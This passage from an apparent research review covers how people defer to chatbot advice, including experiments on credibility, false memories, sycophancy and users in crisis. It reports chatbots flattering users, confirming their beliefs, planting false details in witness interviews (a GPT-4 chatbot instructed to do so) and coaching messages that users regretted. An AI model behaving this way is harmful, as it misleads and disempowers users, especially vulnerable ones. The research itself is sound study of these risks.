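Detailed reasoning is a fairly good sign of knowledge in a person, because most people find it hard to improvise, but it is a poorer sign in a language model, which can produce it for either side of a question. On the last question in the same experiment, human advisers succeeded 65 per cent of the time when arguing for the truth and 33 per cent when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78 and 63 per cent for the chatbot. The chatbot's gap was narrower, although the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

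Apparent goodwill is another part of source credibility. Participants in the donation experiment rated their adviser's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, based partly on whether it was honest and cared about their interests. They gave the AI an average of 5.64 and the human advisers 4.35. The more they felt an adviser of either kind had agreed with them, the less manipulative they found it, so people may be reading agreement as a sign of good intentions.

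People may be more willing to follow a chatbot with a good record when its explanations are easy to read. Jones and colleagues compared advisers that had answered all of the first four questions correctly with advisers that had answered only half correctly. Participants learned the correct answer after each question. On the fifth question, they adopted the always-right chatbot's answer 90 per cent of the time and the half-right chatbot's answer 55 per cent of the time. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, which is no reliable difference. Jones and colleagues suggest that the humans' clumsy explanations undermined their good record. For example, one adviser supported a correct answer by saying that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity".

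The human advisers in both experiments were strangers with no special knowledge of the subject, so these comparisons do not show that people prefer a chatbot's advice to a doctor's or a close friend's.

Finally, advice can seem credible because it fits the person. For advice that people later acted on, the clearest evidence of this is the 4-point effect of personal information in the UK trial. Experiments with other kinds of personalisation have had less consistent results.

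### Advisers that are always wrong

If credibility depends on how a reply sounds, a chatbot that is always wrong should be able to stay credible. The first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, with 123 and 128 students, support this. As in their experiment on feedback, a chatbot discussed four questions with each student and then disagreed with the student about a fifth. Unlike in that experiment, some students had a chatbot that was right half the time, and the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second.

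| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | Students who adopted its fifth answer, with feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was again as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The percentages are higher than in the experiment described earlier, where students defended an answer they felt about 95 per cent sure of. Doubt therefore makes people much easier to sway, and it is often why they seek personal advice.

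The people who most need advice may also be the worst at telling whether it is good. Jones and colleagues estimated from all four experiments that people who were 50 per cent confident in their own answer were only about 1 percentage point more likely to accept a true claim from a chatbot than a false one, compared with about 17 points for people who were 90 per cent confident.

Students could tell that a chatbot was unreliable and still follow its advice. Those who received feedback rated the always-wrong chatbot 2.5 out of 7 for how likely they were to follow it in real life, yet 61 per cent had just adopted its answer. Even students without feedback noticed that it was wrong more often than the always-right one, but they were no less likely to follow it.

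The students were also unsure why the chatbot was wrong. Those with feedback thought it about equally likely that the chatbot had made honest mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them. They could tell something was wrong, but not whether the chatbot lacked expertise or trustworthiness. The difference matters because it may be safe to ask a merely ignorant adviser about another subject, but a deceptive one could mislead on any subject.

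The students had no financial incentive to be accurate, and the chatbot had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary errors. The comparison between good and bad records is more informative because the chatbot had the same instructions in both cases.

People generally trusted the chatbot from the first question and lost trust only when feedback exposed its errors. Personal advice rarely comes with such feedback.

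### Warmth, personal framing and memory

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested whether warmth and personal framing make a chatbot more influential. They told 407 people in the UK about an imaginary city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts. After talking to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, they decided again.

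All participants received the same arguments, but the assistant's manner varied. A warm assistant praised the participant's questions and used emojis. A "contextualised" one used analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies to explain its points. In theory, these analogies make a message feel familiar and relevant, and so more believable.

The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personal framing alone weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the added praise and analogies may have looked like attempts to persuade, or diluted the arguments. Personal references may also have seemed out of place in an otherwise neutral reply.

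The assistant's manner had no detectable effect on decisions. In every version, 54 to 60 per cent of people who had first approved the budget switched to rejecting it. Only 9.5 per cent of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. Since there was no correct decision, these figures can show deference but not overreliance. They may also overstate how far people prefer an AI to experts, because the assistant spoke last and the experts could not reply.

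Neither warmth nor personal framing changed how much people trusted the assistant. Trust in its competence did predict siding with it, but the researchers measured trust after the decision. People who scored high on agreeableness, a tendency to be cooperative and considerate, trusted the assistant more but were less likely to side with it against the experts, perhaps because they were inclined to defer to the experts too. A person's general trustfulness is therefore a poor predictor of which source they will follow when two disagree.

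The finding on warmth seems to conflict with the same researchers' web-search experiment, in which a warm tone roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. That experiment used factual questions, while this one involved weighing a public budget, a formal task in which praise may be less welcome. The two experiments give little reason to expect warmth to have the same effect in every task.

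These were single conversations, and a chatbot with information about its user might gain influence gradually. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire about the participant's life and personality, and a third's had only the current conversation.

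All three groups came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it, at about the same rate. Personalisation had no detectable effect on these changes. Repeated use therefore seems to build credibility with or without memory. However, the experiment had no group without a chatbot, and the roughly 10 per cent of participants who dropped out may have included people who disliked it.

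Personalisation made people less receptive to advice at first. After the first day, both personalised groups reported taking up less advice than the group without personalisation, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, so people cannot have been reacting to being remembered. Its instructions on how to personalise replies may have changed its manner in a way that put people off. The group with questionnaire profiles largely caught up over the following days.

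This differs from the UK trial, where personal information made people slightly more likely to follow the advice. The two studies used different measures, one of what people said they had done weeks later and the other of how they responded to the advice on the day. The wording of the chatbot's instructions may also matter. Both results are compatible with a small effect that depends on how the developer uses the information.

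Akbulut and colleagues also tested overreliance. Participants thought up new uses for a household object, believing that part of a bonus depended on the uses being plausible. The chatbot offered some plausible suggestions and some impossible ones. On average, people whose chatbot had memory accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions than people whose chatbot had no personal information, but they did not accept detectably more impossible ones. This was one of many exploratory comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance. Suggestions about household objects are also easier to judge than suggestions about a marriage.

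Chatbot advice may also affect where people seek help next. After five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts. Those whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations or had no personal information about them also became less comfortable asking people, while those whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that recalls yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and so more easily takes a person's place. This does not explain why the chatbot with no personal information had the same effect.

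### Reported following and real money

The donation experiment tested whether advice changes a decision that costs people money. The 423 participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. They first discussed the split with a chatbot or another participant, or had no discussion. Participants found the chatbot's advice considerably more convincing than the human's.

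Average donations were £25.80 after advice from the chatbot, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers calculated that the results were only about 2.4 times as likely if the chatbot had no effect as if it had one. This is weak evidence of no effect, and a real difference of several pounds is still possible.

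In the UK trial, three quarters of people followed a chatbot's advice about their own lives, but this figure includes people who would have done the same thing without the advice. It therefore does not contradict the finding that a chatbot's advice leaves donations unchanged. Suppose a chatbot advises 100 poor sleepers to give up afternoon coffee and 75 later report that they did. If 60 of them would have given it up anyway, the advice changed the behaviour of only 15. The trial cannot show how many people changed their behaviour because of the advice, since it had no group that brought a personal problem and received no advice. The advice probably did influence some people, because participants were more likely to follow advice that they had found surprising.

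Advice can also influence people without changing the average. If a chatbot suggests £37 to one person who planned to give £10 and another who planned to give £64, and both follow the advice, the average donation stays at £37. In the donation experiment, chatbot advice did not detectably change the average donation, but some participants may still have followed it.

The decisions also differed in what people stood to lose and how sure they already were. Much advice about health or relationships is to do something people already want to do, such as exercise more or ring a friend, and a half-hearted attempt may count as following it. Giving away £20 of a prize, by contrast, is a definite loss. People also knew roughly how generous they wanted to be, and the amount they named before the conversation strongly predicted the amount they chose afterwards. The students in the experiments on wrong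 advisers had no such preference to guide them when a chatbot challenged an answer they were unsure of.

The advice itself may have been the main reason that donations did not change. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, when it named an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. The model seems to have adjusted its recommendations to what people already wanted to do, so its advice gave them little reason to change their minds.

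## Suggestibility: how agreement and leading statements change beliefs

A chatbot that agrees with what people already think, as the one in the donation experiment seems to have done, can still make them surer of it. A woman who half suspects that a friend is avoiding her might tell a chatbot so, read that her suspicion makes sense, and end the conversation convinced. A chatbot can also introduce a new idea, for example by asking how long the friend has been jealous of her. The question presupposes that the friend is jealous, and the woman may start to remember old conversations as signs of jealousy.

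### Leading questions and pressure

In Gudjonsson's test, 15 of the 20 questions are misleading, according to *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly*. Five of these are true-or-false questions, five offer two alternatives that are both wrong, and five assume a plausible detail that isn't in the story. *Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children* gives the example "Did John grab the boy's arm or shoulder?"

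The total score is the sum of yield, the number of misleading questions a person accepts, and shift, the number of answers they change after the examiner criticizes them. Shift counts any change, even from a wrong answer to a right one, so it measures how people respond to pressure rather than their accuracy. Yield and shift emerged as separate factors among the 560 students who took the German online version, so a person who accepts misleading questions will not necessarily give way when someone contradicts them.

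People sometimes accept a false detail just to get through an interview, so accepting it doesn't mean they remember it. *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate to immediate and delayed suggestibility* describes how some researchers test recall again a week later to see whether the misleading details have entered the person's memory.

### False memories of a robbery

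*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used the same logic with a chatbot as the interviewer. One of the researchers was Elizabeth Loftus, whose work in the 1970s had shown that the wording of a question can alter what eyewitnesses report. The researchers showed 200 adults a silent video of an armed robbery. Three quarters of them then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained a false detail. One question mentioned the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

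Some participants answered questions on an online form, and others answered a scripted "AI police chatbot". A third group answered a chatbot using OpenAI's GPT-4, which also commented on their answers. The researchers had instructed it to confirm answers that accepted a false detail, often with some elaboration, and to tell people who resisted that their answer did not fit the evidence. Everyone then took a memory test, and nearly all repeated it a week later.

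| Group | False details accepted the same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the memory test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are shares of the five false details, not of people. The average participant in the last group accepted 1.8 of the five.

Leading questions from the scripted chatbot raised the rate by 16 percentage points over that of people who got no questions, and the comments added about 10 more. In the comments, the chatbot praised people who accepted the false detail and pressured people who did not, so it is unclear whether praise or pressure had more effect. One participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that the answer did not match its records and that only a few people had noticed the tattoo, and the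 participant later reported having seen it.

The gap between the last group and the group without questions narrowed from 26 to 16 points over the week because the group without questions partly caught up. That group had seen the false details in the first memory test, which may have been enough to plant some false memories.

Chan and colleagues also report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high among people who used the commenting chatbot as among people who were asked no questions. But their confidence score seems to count people with no false memories as zero, so part of this difference comes from the chatbot producing more false memories.

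The researchers did not measure suggestibility as a trait, so we can't tell whether people who score high on Gudjonsson's test are also the ones a chatbot misleads most. Age, gender, education and need for cognition had no significant effect on false memories. People with less experience of chatbots formed more false memories, and so did people with more experience of AI in general. These two kinds of experience probably go together, and opposite effects from overlapping measures are often a statistical artefact. The researchers also did not test whether any trait mattered more with a chatbot than with a form.

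The chatbot behaved as instructed, so the experiment shows what a chatbot can do to a witness's memory, not what ordinary chatbots usually do. But like the police interviewer, a chatbot giving personal advice did not witness the events it discusses. It has only the user's account of an argument, so any detail it adds is a guess.

### A model of a user and a flattering chatbot

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether careful reasoning is enough to keep users from giving too much weight to a chatbot's agreement with what they already believe. The user in the model is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she revises her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require.

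She is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the model they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. She states an opinion. She voices each view as often as she believes it, so if she is 60 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two relevant pieces of news, each of which may be alarming or reassuring.
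3. It reports one piece. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it chooses whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She updates her belief, assuming at first that the chatbot is always impartial.

The update multiplies her old odds by the strength of the evidence:

new odds of "dangerous" = old odds × (chance of this report if vaccines are dangerous / chance of it if they are safe)

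In the simulations, a piece of news is alarming with probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. Suppose a user starts at even odds and says she is worried about the flu jab. The chatbot has one alarming and one reassuring story, and it reports the alarming one. Her new odds are 1 × (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5, so she is 60 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous. A second alarming story takes her to 69 per cent. Once she has heard 12 more alarming stories than reassuring ones, she is over 99 per cent sure, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral.

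Her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumes that the chatbot chose the story at random. A chatbot that always flatters but reports only true stories will give her an alarming one unless both stories are reassuring. This happens 84 per cent of the time if vaccines are dangerous (1 − 0.4²) and 64 per cent of the time if they are safe (1 − 0.6²). The right odds are therefore 0.84 / 0.64, or about 1.3, which should make her 57 per cent sure rather than 60. If the chatbot always flatters and can also invent stories, its agreement carries no information and she should stay at 50 per cent.

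A small error in each round grows because her opinion affects what she hears next. With an impartial chatbot, 60 per cent of the stories are reassuring whatever she says, so they lead her to the truth over time. With the truthful flatterer, the stories still reassure her on average while she is less than about 71 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous. Above that level, she voices her fear so often that the average story strengthens it.

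Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate. Spirals almost never happened at a rate of 0 but were significantly more common at 0.1. At a rate of 1, half of users spiralled, because the chatbot only echoed their first opinion, which was as likely to be wrong as right. A chatbot that invented stories regardless of the user's opinion caused fewer spirals, so agreement does harm beyond that of false information. Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true stories reduced spirals but did not eliminate them.

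As a rough guide to real systems, the researchers cite measurements by Fanous and colleagues that put the rate at 50 to 70 per cent for leading models in 2025. The rate may also depend on how much the chatbot knows about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) tested models with two weeks of real conversations from 38 users. The largest increases in excessive agreement occurred with user profiles stored in memory, including a 45 per cent increase for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If this holds more widely, the people who use a chatbot most may also get the most flattering answers, and with them a greater chance of bad advice.

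### When the user knows about the flattery

Chandra and colleagues then gave the user full knowledge of how the chatbot might flatter her, but not of how often it did. She had to estimate the sycophancy rate from its replies while working out whether vaccines were safe. This greatly reduced spirals, which stayed below 2 per cent at every rate, and she usually came to ignore a chatbot that flattered constantly.

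She remained vulnerable to a chatbot that flattered her only sometimes. When the chatbot could invent stories, spirals were significantly more common at sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5 than with an impartial chatbot, but they became rarer from 0.6 upwards as the flattery grew obvious. A flattering chatbot limited to true stories misled her more often than one that could invent them, probably because flattery is harder to detect when the stories are true.

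Some of these errors are unavoidable, because anyone who treats 99 per cent as certain will occasionally be certain of something false. For this user, that should happen in at most about 1 per cent of conversations, averaged over the sycophancy rates she thinks possible. So the model gives good reason to warn people about sycophancy, though the remaining risk could matter across hundreds of millions of users. Real people may benefit less from a warning. Chandra and colleagues cite several experiments in which some participants who noticed the flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it.

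The model shows that spirals are possible without any lapse in reasoning, but not how common they are. The researchers chose the strength of the evidence arbitrarily, and the user in their model has no doctor, friend or newspaper to give her information that doesn't depend on her own opinion.

### More confidence without more truth

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar idea by asking 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. Most people think of something like "even numbers going up by two", but the rule was only that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants gave their best guess and said how sure they were of it. Between rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that was meant to help.

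If the chatbot picks sequences to fit the guess, it might show 8-10-12 to someone who suspects "going up by two". The chatbot would have shown a fitting sequence for any guess, but to the person this looks like a successful test. Batista and Griffiths proved that if ideal reasoners mistake examples chosen this way for independent evidence, the group's average belief does not move towards the truth. If 30 per cent favour a wrong rule at the start, the expected share later is still 30 per cent, but each of those people will be more certain.

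| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| No instruction, but told to praise the participant | 11.8% | – |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (the default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

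The default chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Random sequences led to about five times as many discoveries, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. The planned comparison between confirming and contradicting sequences showed no statistically significant difference in discovery, but a large and clear difference in confidence.

Even with random sequences, about 70 per cent of people failed to find the rule. The sequences mainly helped people realise that they had not found it. The random-sequence group had the most missing final ratings, 16 per cent compared with 2 per cent in the confirming group, so the exact size of the fall in confidence is uncertain.

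Praise does not seem to have been the main problem. The chatbot instructed to make people feel intelligent did no worse than the default one, which mostly did harm by choosing true examples that fit the user's guess. This may have been sycophancy, or the chatbot may have interpreted the guess as a request for examples. Either way, removing compliments would not fix the problem. The puzzle took about five minutes and had no personal stakes, so people may respond differently when the belief concerns their own marriage or health.

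### Being told you were right

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied AI agreement with users about the users' own behaviour. They first compared replies from 11 models with human replies to the same requests for advice. According to an earlier version with the same title (2025), the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in about 87 per cent of replies on average, compared with 39 per cent for humans. These figures cover only replies that clearly took a side, and more than half of every model's replies did not.

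They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in the place of someone whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. In one dilemma, a man had announced his wife's pregnancy at the home of his sister-in-law, who had just had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that treated their actions as either justified or unjustified.

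The table gives the difference between the approving and disapproving versions on seven-point scales, with 95 per cent intervals.

| Experiment | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varying the tone of the reply | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined dilemma, varying the named source | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
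| Own conflict, live conversation | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had a firm view of what had happened. Neither a warm, informal tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human significantly changed either outcome, although people trusted the supposed human more. Many participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, and 75 per cent of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approving ones.

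These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the differences combine the effects of approval and criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that a fair midpoint is hard to find because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live experiment, nobody knew who had been in the wrong. Some participants probably had little to apologise for, and the disapproving chatbot gave them worse advice than the approving one.

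A larger experiment suggests that ordinary chatbot advice can do some good despite being sycophantic. Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied 1,500 people in 30 kinds of decision, both moral and non-moral. The chatbot flattered people and gave more reasons for what they were already inclined to do, but its advice still moved them away from their initial leanings on average. Most of the experts he surveyed had not predicted this effect. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened it.

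The two findings are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that took the opposite side, whereas Schwardmann measured whether advice moved people from their starting positions. A flattering reply may still contain a consideration the user had missed, and in Schwardmann's experiment this mattered more than the flattery. The results conflict on what people want. Cheng's participants were about 13 per cent more willing to return to the approving chatbot, while Schwardmann's did not prefer greater sycophancy.

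### Whether personality changes the effect

Cheng and colleagues measured attitudes to AI and the "Big Five" personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness). A trait can predict how much people trust a chatbot without changing how much its agreement sways them. To detect the second effect, researchers have to test whether the approving and disapproving versions differ more in their effect on people who score high on the trait.

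People who liked AI more trusted the chatbot more, whichever side it took. Each extra point on the attitude scale was associated with 0.3 to 0.4 points more trust in both the imagined and the live experiment. More agreeable people were more willing to make amends, also regardless of the chatbot's side. But no personality trait reliably changed how much sycophancy affected people's trust, their willingness to make amends or their belief that they were in the right.

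Attitude to AI is a possible exception. In the first experiment with imagined dilemmas, each extra point of liking for AI increased the effect of approval on people's belief that they were in the right by about 0.3 points. The live experiment did not confirm this. In both experiments, however, each extra point strengthened the effect of approval on willingness to make amends by about 0.2 points. Neither result remained statistically significant after correction for testing many traits at once, but the similar estimates for making amends came from separate samples, which makes a modest effect plausible.

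Approval also had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Perceived objectivity is an opinion about a particular reply, not a stable trait of the person, and people may well find an adviser more objective because it has just agreed with them.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible, not only people already known to be vulnerable. The average effects support this, but they do not show that everyone is equally so. If approval lowered willingness to make amends by 0.75 points in half of the live participants and by 0.25 in the other half, a rough calculation suggests that an experiment of this size would miss the difference more often than not. The researchers also chose fairly mild conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, and the traits they tested did not include loneliness, current distress or mental illness.

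## People in crisis

Cheng and colleagues chose mild conflicts for their experiments, so we can learn little from the results about a user whose husband died last week or who is thinking about suicide. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a mental health crisis as a moment when distress overwhelms a person's capacity to cope, often with suicidal thoughts, self-injury or difficulty functioning. Bereavement, violence or the sudden loss of a job or home can bring one on. A crisis is temporary, and someone coping on Monday may be in crisis by Thursday and out of it a month later.

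A crisis could make people defer more to a chatbot. Late at night it is harder to check its answer with a friend or doctor, and a person who can't sleep or think clearly is less likely to spot a mistake. Many people in crisis also don't know what to do, and Jones and colleagues found that people who were unsure of their own answer could barely tell a chatbot's true claims from its false ones. Urgency may matter less than expected, since the time limit in Shaw and Nave's puzzles did not make people follow wrong answers more often.

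A crisis could also make people defer less. Anger reduced advice-taking in earlier experiments, and someone who feels hopeless may see no point in trying anything a chatbot suggests. Others may firmly refuse to do certain things, such as tell their parents.

Someone with nobody to talk to will probably ask a chatbot more often, and nobody will be there to notice a bad answer before it does damage. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died after confiding suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Her case shows that even someone with a therapist and a close family may disclose such thoughts only to a chatbot, though it is not evidence about deference.

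### Distress in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of distress and harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The researchers examined three kinds of "distortion potential", the risk that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs (reality), with value judgements that were not really their own (value judgement), or acting against their own values (action). They also rated four "amplifying factors", which they expected to make distortion more likely.

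To protect privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those that were barely relevant to the question, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales.

| Scale | What it measures | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|
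| Reality distortion potential | The chatbot could distort the user's beliefs about the world | It confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | The user trusts only its ethical guidance |
| Action distortion potential | The user leaves decisions that depend on personal values to the chatbot | The user does so in many areas of life |
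| Authority projection (amplifying factor) | The user ranks the chatbot's judgement above their own | The user promises to submit to its wisdom |
| Attachment (amplifying factor) | The user forms an emotional bond with the chatbot | The user no longer knows who they are without it |
| Reliance and dependency (amplifying factor) | The user needs the chatbot to function | The user cannot get through a day without it |
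| Vulnerability (amplifying factor) | Distress or circumstances reduce the user's capacity to judge | The user is in acute crisis or immediate danger |

On the vulnerability scale, a person who is sad about a recent breakup but still seeing friends counts as mildly vulnerable. A parent whose child has just been diagnosed with leukaemia counts as moderately vulnerable, and anyone with any suicidal thoughts counts as severely vulnerable.

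In about one conversation in 300, the user showed severe vulnerability. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the severe distortions, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 with severely vulnerable users and 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

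The researchers also looked for "actualised" distortion, meaning explicit signs that a user had adopted a false belief or acted in a way they regretted. They found actualised reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and actualised action distortion in 0.018 per cent, but no clear cases involving value judgements. They checked conversations with moderate as well as severe potential, so the 0.048 per cent is not simply a part of the 0.076 per cent with severe potential. In one cluster of about 50 cases, people sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it immediately. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

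Distortion potential generally rose with the severity of each of the four amplifying factors. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, the share with signs of actualised distortion also rose with each factor, most strongly with authority projection and attachment. This share is a closer measure of susceptibility, because it reflects how often users seemed to be misled when a conversation could have misled them. If the pattern is reliable, a user's view of the chatbot may be a better warning sign than their level of distress.

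### Why the association is hard to interpret

Vulnerable users may differ from other users in what they talk about. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe distortion potential, compared with about 5 per cent of those about health and below 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. Any difference in distortion potential between vulnerable users and others may therefore partly reflect the topics they discuss. The severely vulnerable users in the researchers' summaries also tended to have long conversations, often with dozens or hundreds of exchanges, which give signs of both distress and distortion more opportunities to appear. Distortion could also contribute to vulnerability, if a chatbot makes someone more distressed by confirming their fears.

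The same model rated both the user's state and the outcome, so it may have rated the chatbot's replies more harshly when it detected that a user was in crisis. Its instructions partly required this by telling it to rate reality distortion as more severe when the stakes were high, such as in a mental health crisis. The same agreeable reply could therefore count as mild for a calm user and moderate for a suicidal one. The instructions also defined vulnerable users as "more susceptible to harm or disempowerment", which assumes part of the association that the ratings seem to show. The vulnerability scale measures more than crisis, because it counted social isolation and usually rated people under 18 one level higher.

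To check the model's ratings, a person scored 50 conversations on all seven scales. The model's rating matched the person's 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. Large errors were therefore rare, but a one-level error is enough to confuse moderate with severe. The researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples for checking the ratings of actualised distortion.

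Finally, each rating came from a single conversation, so Sharma and colleagues could not see whether someone acted on the advice the next day or whether a friend talked them out of it. Their results make it plausible that people in crisis are more susceptible to bad advice, but do not give a usable estimate of how much more.

### Company figures on suicidal and attached users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gives the same estimate for users who may have a heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The technology newsletter Platformer converted each figure to 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users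 above 900 million, so the same rate would now mean at least 1.35 million people in each group. Some people belong to both groups, so adding the figures would count them twice.

OpenAI made these estimates by writing detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, having outside experts review them, and measuring how often real conversations fitted the descriptions. The count of suicidal users includes only explicit indicators. A separate count found explicit or implicit indicators in 0.05 per cent of messages. The percentage of users is higher, despite the narrower definition, because most messages from a suicidal user may be about other things.

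OpenAI accepts some false alarms to find more of the real cases, but it did not publish a false-alarm rate with these estimates. Because real cases are so rare, even a low rate could greatly inflate the estimates. If the system wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users who were not suicidal, those users would make up about 0.1 per cent of all users, or two thirds of the reported figure. The system will also miss people who hide their intentions or only hint at them. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

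The rate of one in 300 for Claude is a share of conversations, not people, and it covers abuse, severe isolation and other emergencies as well as suicidal thoughts, so it is not directly comparable.

These figures measure exposure, not what people did with the replies. OpenAI also reported that in more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. Clinicians who rated replies to sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which suggests that what counts as good advice in a crisis is often unclear.

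### What people did after turning to a chatbot

Ajmani and colleagues recruited 53 adults through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a US charity, and asked each to describe one memorable time they had used a chatbot in a crisis. Conflict or loss in a relationship had set off 40 per cent of the crises, a worsening mental health condition 28 per cent, and general overwhelm 25 per cent. Only four people had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal.

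About a third said they had no access to a professional or friend at the time, including some who had a regular therapist. Another third feared that people would judge them, and about a quarter did not want to be a burden. One respondent's only source of support was the boyfriend she was having problems with. Only 19 per cent asked for advice, while 44 per cent used the chatbot to vent and 11 per cent asked for information.

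Afterwards, 60 per cent took a step that Ajmani and colleagues consider helpful in a crisis: 22 per cent used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20 per cent sought professional care and 18 per cent talked to someone they knew. One person described the chatbot as a "life-saving bridge" until they could call their therapist in the morning. These accounts are evidence that chatbots can help some people through a crisis, but only the first group clearly followed a chatbot's suggestion. The others might have sought help anyway.

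Nobody reported calling a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending it. One respondent found the repeated referrals frustrating and eventually went to sleep. Sharma and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a group of conversations with people in acute suicidal crisis, who refused to contact crisis services or anyone they knew and sometimes became angry at the suggestion. These people depended on the chatbot for company but still rejected its most important advice, so heavy reliance on a chatbot in a crisis does not mean that a person will do whatever it recommends.

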